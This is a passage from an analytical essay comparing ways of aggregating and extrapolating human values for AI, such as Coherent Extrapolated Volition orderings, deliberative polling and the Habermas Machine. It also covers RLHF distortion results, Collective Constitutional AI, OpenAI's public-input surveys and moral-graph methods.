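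A larger poll found more movement on policy. In *America in One Room*, held in Texas in September 2019, more than 500 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend discussing immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. A control group answered the questionnaires without attending. Fishkin and colleagues reported that Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on many of the issues that had divided them most, and felt more warmly towards each other. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to enter legally fell from 79% to 40%, and Democrats became less enthusiastic about some costly social programmes. A follow-up about a year later found that participants voted differently from the control group, so the weekend had some lasting effect.

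It is harder to tell whether their values changed. A voter who learns how long legal applications take may change his mind about the policy while caring as much as before about border control. That would still support extrapolating first, which also corrects factual beliefs, but it wouldn't show that conflicts between basic values disappear.

Who takes part in a discussion can determine whether it reduces disagreement. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie described an experiment with about 60 people from two cities in Colorado, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Participants discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups with others from their own city. Members of each group came to agree more with one another, but the Boulder groups generally became more liberal and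 the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, so disagreement between the cities grew.

The Colorado groups had no balanced briefings or expert panels, so they differed from Deliberative Polls in more than their membership. Still, the contrast suggests that an AI could produce either convergence or division by choosing whom its simulated people talk to. Putting everyone in mixed groups might be the fairest choice, but it wouldn't neutrally predict how people would have developed in their own communities.

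### Agreement written by a machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues tested a more direct way of finding agreement. Leibo and colleagues cite this work alongside Yudkowsky's as part of the search for an objective that everyone's better self would endorse. The system, called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, works with small groups who answer a political question in writing. A language model drafts many group statements, a second model predicts how each participant would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose one. Participants criticise the chosen statement, and the system uses their criticisms to revise it.

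This is a modest working example of alternation, although the machine predicts how people will react to a statement rather than what they would think if they were wiser.

The study involved 5,734 participants. They preferred the machine's statements to ones written by human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' views often moved closer together after the process, and a measure of agreement rose by about eight percentage points on average. Successful statements gave weight to minority criticisms as well as the majority's view. The researchers reproduced the main findings in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

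A preference of 56% is a fairly small lead over the human mediators. People can also endorse a statement without agreeing about much, as Ana and Ben might if they both signed a declaration that the village should manage the river responsibly. The machine doesn't check facts either, so a group whose members had opposite beliefs about a dam could all endorse a well-written case for building it. Participants exchanged views only through the machine, so they had fewer chances to discover such a misunderstanding.

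### From a weekend to fifty years

These experiments are most relevant to short-distance extrapolation. They show that ordinary people change their minds when they get information and hear from opponents, sometimes by a lot, and not always towards the extremes. An AI that extrapolated people only as far as a well-run weekend of discussion would probably find some latent agreements, although List and colleagues' results suggest it would also find many disagreements unchanged.

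These weekend discussions provide much less evidence about how people's values would change over fifty years of growing up. Participants go home to the same families, jobs and friends, and a weekend is too short to change their character. A short discussion may clear up the misunderstandings that are easiest to correct and leave the deeper conflicts, in which case early convergence would slow down or stop. It could also understate how far people might move, since someone can take years to accept an argument they reject at first. People who agree to attend may be unusually open to persuasion, and some may give answers they think the organisers want.

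Most of these studies also compare people before and after one discussion, which can't show whether a different discussion would have led them to different conclusions. Researchers could test Marcello's objection more directly by randomly assigning similar people to many groups and giving every group the same facts and arguments in different orders. If the groups reached similar conclusions, that would be evidence against chaos, at least over a few days. If their conclusions differed far more than chance differences in membership could explain, there would be good reason to expect similar divergence when an AI extrapolates people over decades.

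## Who can be overruled under each order

Many disagreements would probably remain after reflection, so an AI that acts for everyone will sometimes have to act against some people's wishes. The order of the two steps affects whom the AI overrules and whether it considers their reasons first.

Baum (2017) argues in *Social choice ethics in artificial intelligence* that designers can't avoid ethical decisions by telling an AI to follow society's views, because society has no single view until somebody decides how to find it. The designers must choose whose views count (which Baum calls standing), how the AI measures those views, and how it combines them. They can't leave these choices to the process, since its answer depends on how they set it up. In the United States, for example, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

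Designers have to decide whose values count before using either order. Counting only adults would exclude many people, since about a quarter of humanity is under 15. Animals and future generations can't easily speak for themselves, and if their values aren't counted, they depend on how much the people who are counted care about them. Extrapolating first may increase that concern before the AI combines people's views, whereas finding the common core first includes only as much of it as people share today.

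The order changes what the AI measures. Baum gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. An AI that watched her drive would conclude she values speed, while one that asked her how she should drive would conclude she values saving energy. If the AI extrapolates first, it predicts what she would decide if she noticed the conflict. If it finds the core first, it uses whichever answer it recorded to search for the core, and after that it no longer has her separate views to correct.

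How an AI measures people's values can greatly change the core it finds. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value future gains and losses compared with present ones. The discount rates range from −6%, which means the future matters more than the present, to infinity, which means the future doesn't matter at all. An AI that based its core on a study with a very high rate could ignore future generations completely.

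Extrapolating first has a similar problem, because somebody must decide how people reflect. Baum doubts that reflecting in groups reliably improves people's views, since groups are prone to groupthink and tend to favour their own members. So if the AI extrapolates people together, a minority could lose its influence before any vote.

The order also changes which values the AI has to combine. Suppose one person wants an absolute ban on heavy pollution and another wants an absolute right to drive as he likes. If the AI finds the common core first, it leaves out both values because not everyone shares them. Under extrapolate-first, the AI finds out whether both people would still refuse to compromise after thinking it through, and has to overrule one of them only if they would.

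### When most people turn out to be selfish

Yudkowsky considers what would happen if only 20% of people cared about being nice, even after extrapolation. The other 80% wouldn't vote to harm themselves, but they might approve a rule that lets anyone with computing power do whatever they like with it, including creating innocent conscious beings and torturing them, because the 80% would lose nothing under that rule. They could also vote to exclude the 20% from later decisions, or to make sure that the 20% grow up selfish too. He calls this "a real possibility" under CEV as he understands it.

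Whether the rule passes depends on how the AI combines people's views. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 80 would each gain 1 from the rule and 20 would each lose 5 because they care so much about the victims. A majority vote passes the rule by 80 to 20, but adding up the gains and losses gives 80 − 100 = −20, so it fails. CEV's original definition of coherence also takes strength of feeling into account. According to Arbital, even a small group strongly opposed to hurting animals could therefore probably prevent it, if most people gain little from hurting them. But Yudkowsky made this weighting optional.

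Blocking the rule helps only if the default is safe. If the AI does nothing whenever people disagree, anyone with a powerful enough computer can torture the beings they create, even without a rule that permits it. The 20% would then need to get torture prohibited, which the 80% might block. The victims have no say because they don't exist yet when the AI decides whose views to count.

Yudkowsky could have tried to prevent this by writing a bill of rights into the process the AI starts with, but he refuses for several reasons. An AI can learn that something is an inalienable right only from people who believe it is. If most extrapolated people don't believe it, programmers who write it in anyway impose a minority's morality on everyone else, and al-Qaeda programmers could do the same with their own list. He also expects that he would get at least three rights wrong if he wrote down ten. Extra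 rules also add complexity and might forbid something that makes more sense than the programmers realised.

Yudkowsky guesses that whatever people choose to replace CEV with will include a bill of rights, perhaps one that binds their descendants forever, but he wants humanity to write it.

This is a better argument against a long list of rights than against protecting everyone's place in the process. If the 80% can exclude the 20% in the first round, only part of humanity will write the bill of rights. Yudkowsky starts with a collective process because he wants to avoid steps that people can't reverse, and losing one's vote could easily be such a step. A rule that nobody may lose their place in the process would fit his reasons quite well, although it wouldn't protect beings who never had a place.

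The 80/20 case may also be far-fetched. Yudkowsky thinks most people want to be better than they are, although he admits his intuition is worthless as evidence. He also thinks extrapolating far enough might produce a kinder humanity.

Baum points out that reflection can make people's views worse. The philosopher David Benatar argues that bringing people into existence can harm them but can't benefit them, and concludes that humanity should die out. Baum presumes that Benatar didn't want this before he thought so hard about it. One philosopher wouldn't decide a vote of eight billion people, but nobody knows how common such conclusions would be if everyone reflected that much.

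Core-first has an advantage here. If nearly everyone now believes that torturing innocent beings is wrong, an AI could put that belief in the core and keep it fixed during idealisation, so that later selfishness or clever philosophy couldn't overturn it.

### Bargaining with people who want to hurt others

A minority can do harm as well as a majority. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) describes how a tiny minority could do so if extrapolated people bargain over what the AI does.

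In the version he criticises, each person has a delegate in a parliament. The delegates negotiate as though the AI will choose one vote at random and carry it out, although it won't. This gives every delegate some bargaining power. Without it, a bare majority could do anything it wanted to everyone else.

Suppose 1% of people are fanatics who believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst possible punishment. Cederborg assumes that this is a sincere moral view, that it survives extrapolation, and that each delegate represents their person perfectly. The numbers are only illustrative, and each side has its own scale.

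| Outcome | Value to a fanatic | Value to a heretic |
|---|---:|---:|
| No punishment | 0 | 1 |
| Lesser punishment | 0.5 | −1,000 |
| Maximum punishment | 1 | −1,000,000 |
| 1% chance of maximum punishment, otherwise none | 0.01 | about −9,999 |

The delegates expect the gamble in the last row if they don't reach a deal. Both sides prefer the lesser punishment to that gamble, so the heretics' delegates have a reason to vote for their own people's punishment. The fanatics would settle for anything worth more than 0.01 to them, so the deal might be milder. But if they care only about punishment, every deal they accept will include some. The heretics also can't rely on the lesser punishment being bearable, because a superintelligence can always think of something far worse to compare it with.

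The problem arises without anyone in the parliament bluffing or breaking the rules. Cederborg traces it to a person having no special say over which preferences about her the AI adopts. Her vote on how the AI treats her counts the same as the vote of a stranger who hates her. He argues that this applies to any AI that does what a group wants. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) discusses the class of proposals in which a sovereign AI takes its goal from the global population.

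Yudkowsky accepted the objection to the parliament in a note he added to Arbital's page in 2023. He imagines that 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Picking a dictator at random is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to everyone else, slightly worse than nothing. The 1% could therefore demand the entire future in return for doing no harm. He agrees that this is more than enough reason not to start negotiations from a random dictator.

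The parliament was meant to protect minorities like the animal-rights supporters. It lets them concentrate their limited influence on the issue they care about most, but it also lets the fanatics do the same.

One alternative is to start from the world without the AI and allow only changes that leave nobody worse off by their own standards. Suppose there are nine heretics and one fanatic, and the AI can make 20 cakes. The fanatic likes getting cake but dislikes the heretics getting any. If he receives eleven cakes and each heretic gets one, everyone gains. This split isn't very fair, but nobody is punished.

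Requiring a change to be acceptable to everyone may not work for eight billion people. Somebody might sincerely believe that an AI which lets heretics go unpunished is worse than no AI at all, whatever other benefits it brings. If even one heretic objects to punishment, no change is acceptable to both of them, and the AI can't do anything. Defenders reply that such a belief might not survive extrapolation, since it may depend on a false picture of the universe. But it would have to disappear in every person who holds it.

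Cederborg proposes a different remedy, which protects everyone, including the fanatics. The AI should ignore any preference about a person unless the preference reflects concern for her well-being or she would approve of the AI taking it into account. The fanatics' wish to punish her then doesn't count, so they can't use it as a threat.

This is a much better answer to the fanatics than giving everyone a veto, but it leaves hard cases. An inquisitor might want to burn a heretic to save her soul, and sincerely count this as concern for her well-being. Extrapolate-first would correct his belief about burning and souls, if it is false, before applying the rule, while core-first would apply the rule to his present beliefs and might let the preference through. But a woman today can say whether she approves, whereas her extrapolated self might approve of something she would find appalling. The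 rule also covers only the people whose values the AI consults, so the tortured beings in the 80/20 case would still be unprotected.

Finding the common core first can avoid the bargaining if a value enters the core only when everyone shares it. This keeps out the fanatics' hatred, like other prejudices, but it also keeps out any rule against persecuting heretics, because the fanatics would reject such a rule.

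### Losing before anyone reflects

Under core-first, a minority can lose because the AI combines people's views before anyone has considered the minority's reasons. Most people once accepted excluding women from voting, for example. Imagine a village of 100 adults, half of them women, where only men can vote in the assembly. The AI asks everyone about this, and 20 women object. The 50 men and the other 30 women accept it, some because they've never known anything else.

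Suppose 40 of those 80 people would change their minds if they understood what the 20 women know about living under the rule. The women might know, for example, that the assembly always opens the common fields on a date that suits households with grown sons, so widows lose part of their harvest.

| What the AI requires | Core-first | Extrapolate-first |
|---|---|---|
| A majority | Women stay excluded, 80 to 20 | Women get the vote, 60 to 40 |
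| Everyone's agreement | No agreement, so nothing changes | No agreement, so nothing changes |

If majority rule decides what goes into the core, core-first includes the exclusion of women and leaves out the widows' experience. As with slavery, idealising the core could then overturn the exclusion only if the villagers' shared values already count against it.

Extrapolating first gives the 20 women a chance to persuade the others, but it doesn't guarantee that they will persuade enough of them. If only 20 of the others changed their minds, the women would still lose by 60 to 40, although the AI would have considered their reasons first. If the AI needs everyone's agreement, extrapolating first makes no difference in this village.

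The result could be the same even if the designers had given standing only to the men. If at least 26 of the 50 came to see the rule as unfair, they could extend the vote to women, much as happened in the history Baum describes. Under core-first, the men could do this only if their present shared values already included the reasons for it.

The way the AI collects present views can also give some people too much weight. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter, and a small group quickly taught it to be obscene. Baum compares this to letting people "vote early and often". A core built from online posts would have the same flaw, and people who never post would be the easiest to miss.

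### The present consensus as a veto

A core can also stop changes that nearly everyone later wants. Suppose the villagers put "only men vote" in a core that the idealising step can't alter. A generation later, 95 of the 100 might reject it, but the AI would still enforce it. Yudkowsky raises this problem about the Last Judge, rather than a core, when he asks whether the past should have a veto over the future.

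A similar problem arises if the AI may change something only when everyone agrees. This rule protects minorities from new harms, but it most helps those who benefit from the starting arrangement, because any one of them can veto a change. If the village already excludes women, a single man who likes things as they are can keep them excluded.

The American Senate shows how a protection can become permanent. As Baum notes, the states agreed in 1787 to have two senators each, whatever their population, to protect the small states. Small states therefore have more influence per person, and under the Constitution no state can lose its equal representation without its own consent. That may have been a fair concession to reach an agreement at the time, but it still binds people born long afterward.

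Core-first could reduce this danger by letting later reflection revise the core. But the core protects against selfish majorities and extreme philosophy because the idealising step cannot remove anything from it. The more freely people can revise the core, the less it protects anyone from bad reflection.

### People with bad standards for reflection

Under extrapolate-first, the AI has to decide what counts as improving a person's views. The person's own standards may be bad, even though using them seems respectful. For example, a fanatic may believe that a good person never listens to heretics. If the AI follows this standard, his extrapolated self will never hear the arguments that might have changed his mind.

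The AI safety researchers Stuart Armstrong and Wei Dai disagreed about this in an online exchange. Armstrong proposes to start with judgments people make in ordinary situations, such as that one outcome is better than another or that an action was a mistake, and to leave out those they would make only under unusual influences, such as drugs or brain surgery. People's higher-level preferences, such as a greedy man's wish to be less greedy, can change how the AI weighs and combines the rest. Strong higher-level preferences can replace much of the method. Armstrong wants an adequate summary of each person's values and doubts that there is a best one.

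Wei Dai worries that many people's higher-level preferences are terrible. He would be less concerned if the AI applied the method to a careful philosopher such as William MacAskill. He also thinks there may be moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If there are, people who reflect by different standards and reach opposite conclusions can't all be right, and an AI that follows everyone's standards might give the true morality only a small share of the world's resources. He thinks some "metaphilosophical paternalism" might then be necessary, where the AI holds people to better standards of reasoning than their own.

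Armstrong replied that he would give more weight to someone's ordinary preferences when their higher-level preferences are bad. He was also working on how to handle people who are ignorant but confident. He thinks it very unlikely that anyone will find compelling evidence for a single true morality, but says he would defer to it if they did.

Armstrong concedes in his reply that somebody has to decide which higher-level preferences are bad. If the AI reduces the weight of the fanatic's rule about heretics, it is already overruling his standards. This is easy to justify when the rule keeps him ignorant of facts, but harder when a devout person trusts prayer more than argument.

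Wei Dai's alternative also requires someone to choose the standards. He sees a small hope that people will find a method for philosophy that most philosophically sophisticated people recognise as right, as they did for mathematics and science. Until then, the paternalist would have to impose a method that careful people still dispute.

The order affects how far a bad standard spreads. Under extrapolate-first, the fanatic's standard governs only his own extrapolation, so one fanatic among eight billion people does little damage unless the combining rule gives him too much power. Under core-first, his standard never enters the core because few people share it. But if most people believe that outsiders' testimony doesn't count, core-first could apply that standard to everyone, including people who rightly reject it.

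### Would a floor of rights work under both orders?

A floor of individual rights could protect people from many of these harms. The simplest kind limits the AI's final actions. A ban on torturing anyone, or helping anyone else do so, would apply whether the AI looked for the common core before or after extrapolating. The ban would have to cover conscious beings who don't exist yet, or it wouldn't protect the victims in the 80/20 case.

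A floor like this only limits what the fanatics can threaten. If it forbids torture but allows exile, they can still threaten to exile the heretics. Cederborg's rule is more thorough because it removes the malicious wish itself, but it works on people's preferences, so it depends more on whether the AI has extrapolated them yet. In 2026, *Position* proposed a floor of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and persecution can satisfy all three.

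Rights that depend on consent also work differently under the two orders. Suppose nobody may alter a person's mind without her permission. If her extrapolated self can give permission, the AI might alter her mind while she protests. If only her present self can, she is better protected, but a delusion could lead her to refuse treatment for it.

**If the programmers choose the floor**, it takes effect before anyone can harm anyone else, but Yudkowsky's objection applies in full. Taken literally, his guess gives each right a 70% chance of being correct. If the mistakes are independent, a list of three has about a 34% chance of being entirely correct, and a list of ten about 3%. This favours a very short list. His guess probably overstates the risk for a ban on torture, since it was about ten rights of his own, not the ones people are surest of.

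If everyone living today has to agree on a floor, the fanatics can refuse, and there may not be one. A large majority could adopt a floor without them, but it could also write its prejudices into the list or leave out the people it doesn't care about.

If extrapolated people choose which rights to protect, they may do so with a better understanding of rights than ours. But the people who most need protection from the extrapolated majority would rely on that majority to provide it.

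The insurance argument for settling early also applies here if people choose the floor before the AI reveals how anyone's reflection turns out. Suppose each person has an 80% chance of ending up in the majority and a 20% chance of ending up in the minority. If a floor leaves each member of the majority 1 unit worse off and each member of the minority 100 units better off, each person's expected gain is 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 1 = 19.2 units. Once people know they're in the majority, they expect to lose 1 unit each, and the selfish ones will vote against the floor.

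A short floor chosen this way could still allow for moral growth if later generations could add rights easily but remove them only with very broad support. It would work with either order. Under extrapolate-first, it would mainly protect people from what the majority might become. Under core-first, it would have to protect them from what the majority already believes, so today's majority would be a poor choice to write it.

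## Which order current AI training methods follow

Developers already combine many people's judgments to train AI systems, and their methods take the steps in different orders. These methods only loosely resemble extrapolate-first and core-first, because a trained model generalises by carrying patterns from its examples over to new cases, whereas a person who reflects may decide that some of her own examples were mistakes. If Ana and Ben both reward a chatbot for recommending dams, it will probably recommend more dams. Training on those rewards won't reveal that Ben would object if he knew what a dam does.

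Generalisation can also go wrong by the developers' own standards. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) warns that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and behave in unintended ways in new situations.

### One reward model for everybody

In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of responses and say which they prefer. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which scores responses, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. The reward model also scores responses to requests that no rater saw. So the developers combine people's judgments first and generalise afterwards, as in core-first. But the reward model is more like CAV's summary of everyone's views than a common core in the strict sense, since it includes judgments that some raters reject.

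Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the fitted reward model as the utility function of a "mythical" user whose tastes best explain everybody's choices. This user's tastes depend on how the fitting combines the preferences of real people who disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyzed this combination when there is "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't included in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They proved that with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it wins comparisons with the others.

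In one example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students about college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which is slightly better for most students but much worse for the few who need the money.

With two options, the Borda count gives the same result as a majority vote. With three or more, it can rank another option above the majority's favourite. Suppose ten people compare three styles of answer in pairs, and each always picks the one they prefer.

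| | Value to each of six people | Value to each of the other four | Average value | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Detailed | 10 | 1 | 6.4 | 60% |
| Brief | 1 | 3 | 1.8 | 70% |
| Brief, with jokes | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 20% |

The detailed answer has by far the highest average value and beats each of the others by six votes to four. But the brief answer has the highest Borda count, because all ten people prefer it to the one with jokes. If the developers had left out the answer with jokes, the detailed answer would have won. The answer the reward model scores highest can therefore depend on an option that is nobody's first choice.

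The six people could also get their way by lying. If they claimed to prefer the jokes to the brief answer, the brief answer would win only 40% of its comparisons, and the detailed one would rank first with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have this kind of incentive to lie whenever a reward model pools their choices.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons still ranks responses by average utility if people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every response. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition, because a few people care about the grant far more than anyone cares about the alternatives. They also prove that no method can always recover the average-utility ranking from pooled comparisons alone, however many there are.

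The researchers tested one remedy on a public dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful responses were and others how harmless. A reward model trained on both kinds of judgment, without labels showing which was which, preferred the harmful response for 25% of prompts designed to trick the chatbot. They then trained models to estimate a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. When they ranked responses by the bottom of that range, one version preferred the harmful response for only 13% of these prompts, but it was about two percentage points worse than the ordinary model at judging helpfulness. This is a little like CEV, under which an AI would be reluctant to act where people disagree. It works only because the model estimates the disagreement, which a single score leaves out.

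### How much average welfare pooling can lose

Gölz and colleagues then asked how bad the result can get. They define distortion as the highest average utility a model could have achieved divided by the average utility the trained model achieves. If the distortion is 2, average utility is half of what it could have been.

They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1. Their model of how people choose is the one Hoang uses for Charlie, except that it multiplies the difference between the two utilities by a number β. A higher β means that people choose what they like more reliably. If each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible responses, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

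(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β).

| β | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion that any method can guarantee |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.00 |

The bound gets worse when people make fewer mistakes, because mistakes show how strongly people feel. Someone who slightly prefers tea will sometimes pick coffee, while someone who hates coffee almost never will. If both always picked tea, their choices would look the same.

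For example, suppose β is 5 and there are a hundred possible responses. A fifth of the population values one special response at 1 and the rest at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at 0.1 each. The minority picks the special response 99% of the time and the majority picks it 38% of the time, so overall it wins 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.38, or about 50%, of its comparisons. The other responses also win about half of theirs. The special response has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for any other, but the pooled data make all hundred responses look equally good.

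Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the lowest possible distortion in this setting. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other permitted mixture would beat more than half the time, instead of giving each response a score. RLHF does worse, and its distortion can reach about twice the minimum when β is large.

RLHF gets much worse when developers require the trained model to stay close to the original one, as they usually do. Its distortion can then grow exponentially with β, because a single set of scores can't fit every comparison when people disagree. Suppose raters mostly see comparisons with a response the original model almost never gives. The reward model will fit those comparisons well and may wrongly rank the responses the chatbot actually chooses between.

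These are worst cases, and real populations may lose much less. Gölz and colleagues also study one prompt at a time and don't consider how a model generalises to other prompts. Their results cover only how to combine people's views, so we can't infer from them whether an AI should idealise those views first.

Average utility may not be the right target either. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people to choose the best compromise among health policies that affected three groups differently. One policy might save each group $51 per medical visit, while another might save one group $1 and the other two $101 each. The second has the higher sum, 203 against 153, but the first has the higher product. When the sum and the product favored different policies, participants strongly preferred the one with the higher product. A training method with low distortion could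 still produce compromises that many people consider unfair.

### Different answers for different groups

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proposes a method that adapts a chatbot's responses to the groups a user belongs to. Suppose half of all users value response A at 1 and B at 0, and the other half the reverse. Any policy that treats everyone alike has an average utility of 0.5, but one that gives each half the response it prefers can reach 1.

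Each user may belong to several groups. Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with enough data, their method matches the best guarantee in the table above for every group at once. If nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite response that the model is free to give, the group's distortion approaches 1. If group membership is unrelated to what people want, the old limit still applies.

A test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. The distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning with a single policy.

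This works well for coffee and pizza toppings, where people can each have what they like. It can't settle whether to build the dam, because Ana and Ben share a river. It also adapts to what each group wants now, so a group whose members share a false belief will get answers that suit that belief.

### Finding public agreement, then training on it

The core-first order is easier to see in Constitutional AI. Developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge which of two responses is better. These judgments replace many human ones in training. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, let members of the public write the list.

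For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to be representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals, casting 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, leaving 275 statements. They used software to sort the participants into two groups with different patterns of opinion, then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other.

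Suppose 95% of one group and 50% of the other support a statement. If the first group is twice as large, 80% of all participants support the statement, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475. The constitution took the top-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off at about 0.72, so this statement would have been left out. A large group can't outvote a small one under this method, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) oversimplifies when it calls the process a kind of majority rule. But the method protects only groups that the software detects, so ten people scattered across both groups could object strongly to a rule and have almost no effect on its score.

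The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public's list and the other Anthropic's own. The two lists shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested.

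Its answers to opinion questions were also slightly less like those of Americans in every part of the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. People who disagree about politics could still agree that a chatbot should stay out of politics, which is a mild example of a thin core.

Huang and colleagues didn't ask participants how to trade off one principle against another. This left reflection on the common core to the model, which had to resolve conflicts between the agreed principles in ways the public hadn't agreed on. The researchers also couldn't directly measure how closely the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how closely such a model follows a particular principle.

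### OpenAI's surveys

OpenAI tried a different way of using public input, comparing people's judgments with its Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who ranked four possible responses to each of several difficult requests and explained their choices. A language model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

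Researchers and language models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, focusing on preferences that participants shared. OpenAI staff adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI thus looked for agreement in present judgments before training later models to follow the revised text, which is roughly the core-first order. But the public only advised on the core, and OpenAI's 2026 account of the Model Spec likewise describes public feedback as one of several sources of changes, with staff approving the final text.

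Participants also judged the cases in isolation. They might have preferred a more permissive answer about politics without considering that a campaign could use the same model to persuade millions of people. OpenAI took such risks into account in its internal review, and says that future studies should give people more context and more time to deliberate. Participants would then do a little extrapolation before OpenAI looked for agreement among them. OpenAI also didn't show participants the final proposals, so it couldn't tell whether they would have recognised their own views in them.

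### Learning about each person before combining

Methods that record who gave each answer can avoid some of the problems with pooling. Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues (2018), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used answers from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine, a website where people choose whom a self-driving car should save when it can't save everyone. They estimated a model of each person's preferences, averaged these models into one, and used it to decide new dilemmas.

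They combined the models before predicting anything about a new dilemma, so the method only resembles extrapolate-first. The order makes no difference if each person's score for an outcome is a fixed weighted sum of its features, such as how many children or pedestrians survive, because averaging the weights then gives the same result as averaging the scores. But if people would change their weights after thinking about the dilemmas, averaging first has the problems described earlier.

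Modeling each person separately could help the minority whose preferences are hidden in pooled data. If each person in the example with a hundred responses made ten comparisons between the special response and others, members of the minority would pick it almost every time and the rest about four times. A developer who knew which choices came from the same person could easily tell the groups apart. Gölz and colleagues note that a method could use such patterns when people make more than one comparison, and that enough repeated comparisons would reveal a person's utilities up to a constant.

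But this assumes that β is the same for everyone. If Ben is simply more decisive than Ana, his choices will be more consistent, and the method will assign him stronger preferences. The difficulty of comparing different people's utilities therefore remains, because the comparison depends on an assumption about how people make mistakes.

The Habermas Machine also models people separately before it combines their rankings. Modeling people separately makes it possible to extrapolate each person's values before combining them, but none of these methods predicts what people would want if they understood the questions better.

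### Asking people which values are wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, try to include some reflection. They criticise Collective Constitutional AI for treating vague remarks, such as that an AI should always do the right thing, as shared values. Ana and Ben could both vote for that remark, just as they could both want the river at "the right level".

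In their method, a chatbot interviews people about how an AI should respond to a particular request, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and wants advice. One participant might begin with a political position, such as being pro-choice, and another with obedience to a religious leader. The chatbot asks what matters to them in this situation and summarises each answer on a card. The first might want the AI to help the girl make her own choice without imposing an agenda, and the second might want it to help her find people with more life experience to talk to. These aims are much easier to reconcile than their starting positions.

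Participants then look at pairs of cards and say which value is wiser for that situation. The researchers combine these judgments into a "moral graph", which links each value to one that people consider wiser. A value can therefore rank highly even if few people started with it.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three divisive requests. The Meaning Alignment Institute's earlier report on the trial, *OpenAI x DFT*, says OpenAI funded it. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if others hadn't chosen their value as the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, including women who had sought advice about abortion themselves, often rose to the top without anyone having to decide in advance who counted as an expert.

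This method is close to short-distance extrapolation followed by aggregation. People first work out what lies behind their opinions, and the researchers then combine their answers. The two steps also alternate somewhat, since participants respond to other people's values before the graph is complete. In the village where only men can vote, a method like this might take the widows' experience into account when a poll wouldn't.

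The weak point is that participants judge what is "wiser" by their present standards, so a population that distrusts outsiders could rank an outsider's insight low. The chatbot may also influence participants through its questions and its wording of the cards. People can feel represented and still be wrong about what they would want on reflection. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph to later work, so the trial tests how to collect and combine values but not how a model would generalise from them.

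### Comparing a core with everything people said

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to OpenAI's survey, compares a core with the full range of views behind it. The full set contains about 15,000 criteria that participants wrote or rated for responses to 986 requests. It averages about 15 criteria per request, some of which conflict. The core keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per request.

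One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny (a man having several wives) in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted no moral or religious commentary, while another wanted the response to explain the Islamic context. The core includes a neutral tone, factual evidence, simple analogies and some mention of gender equality, but not the Islamic context.

To test the two versions, the researchers had 982 people rank new responses to 140 of the requests. They then scored the same responses with each version and checked how often the scores put a pair of responses in the same order as the people's average ranking. The full set did so for 75% of pairs and the core did so for 76%, compared with 50% for guessing.

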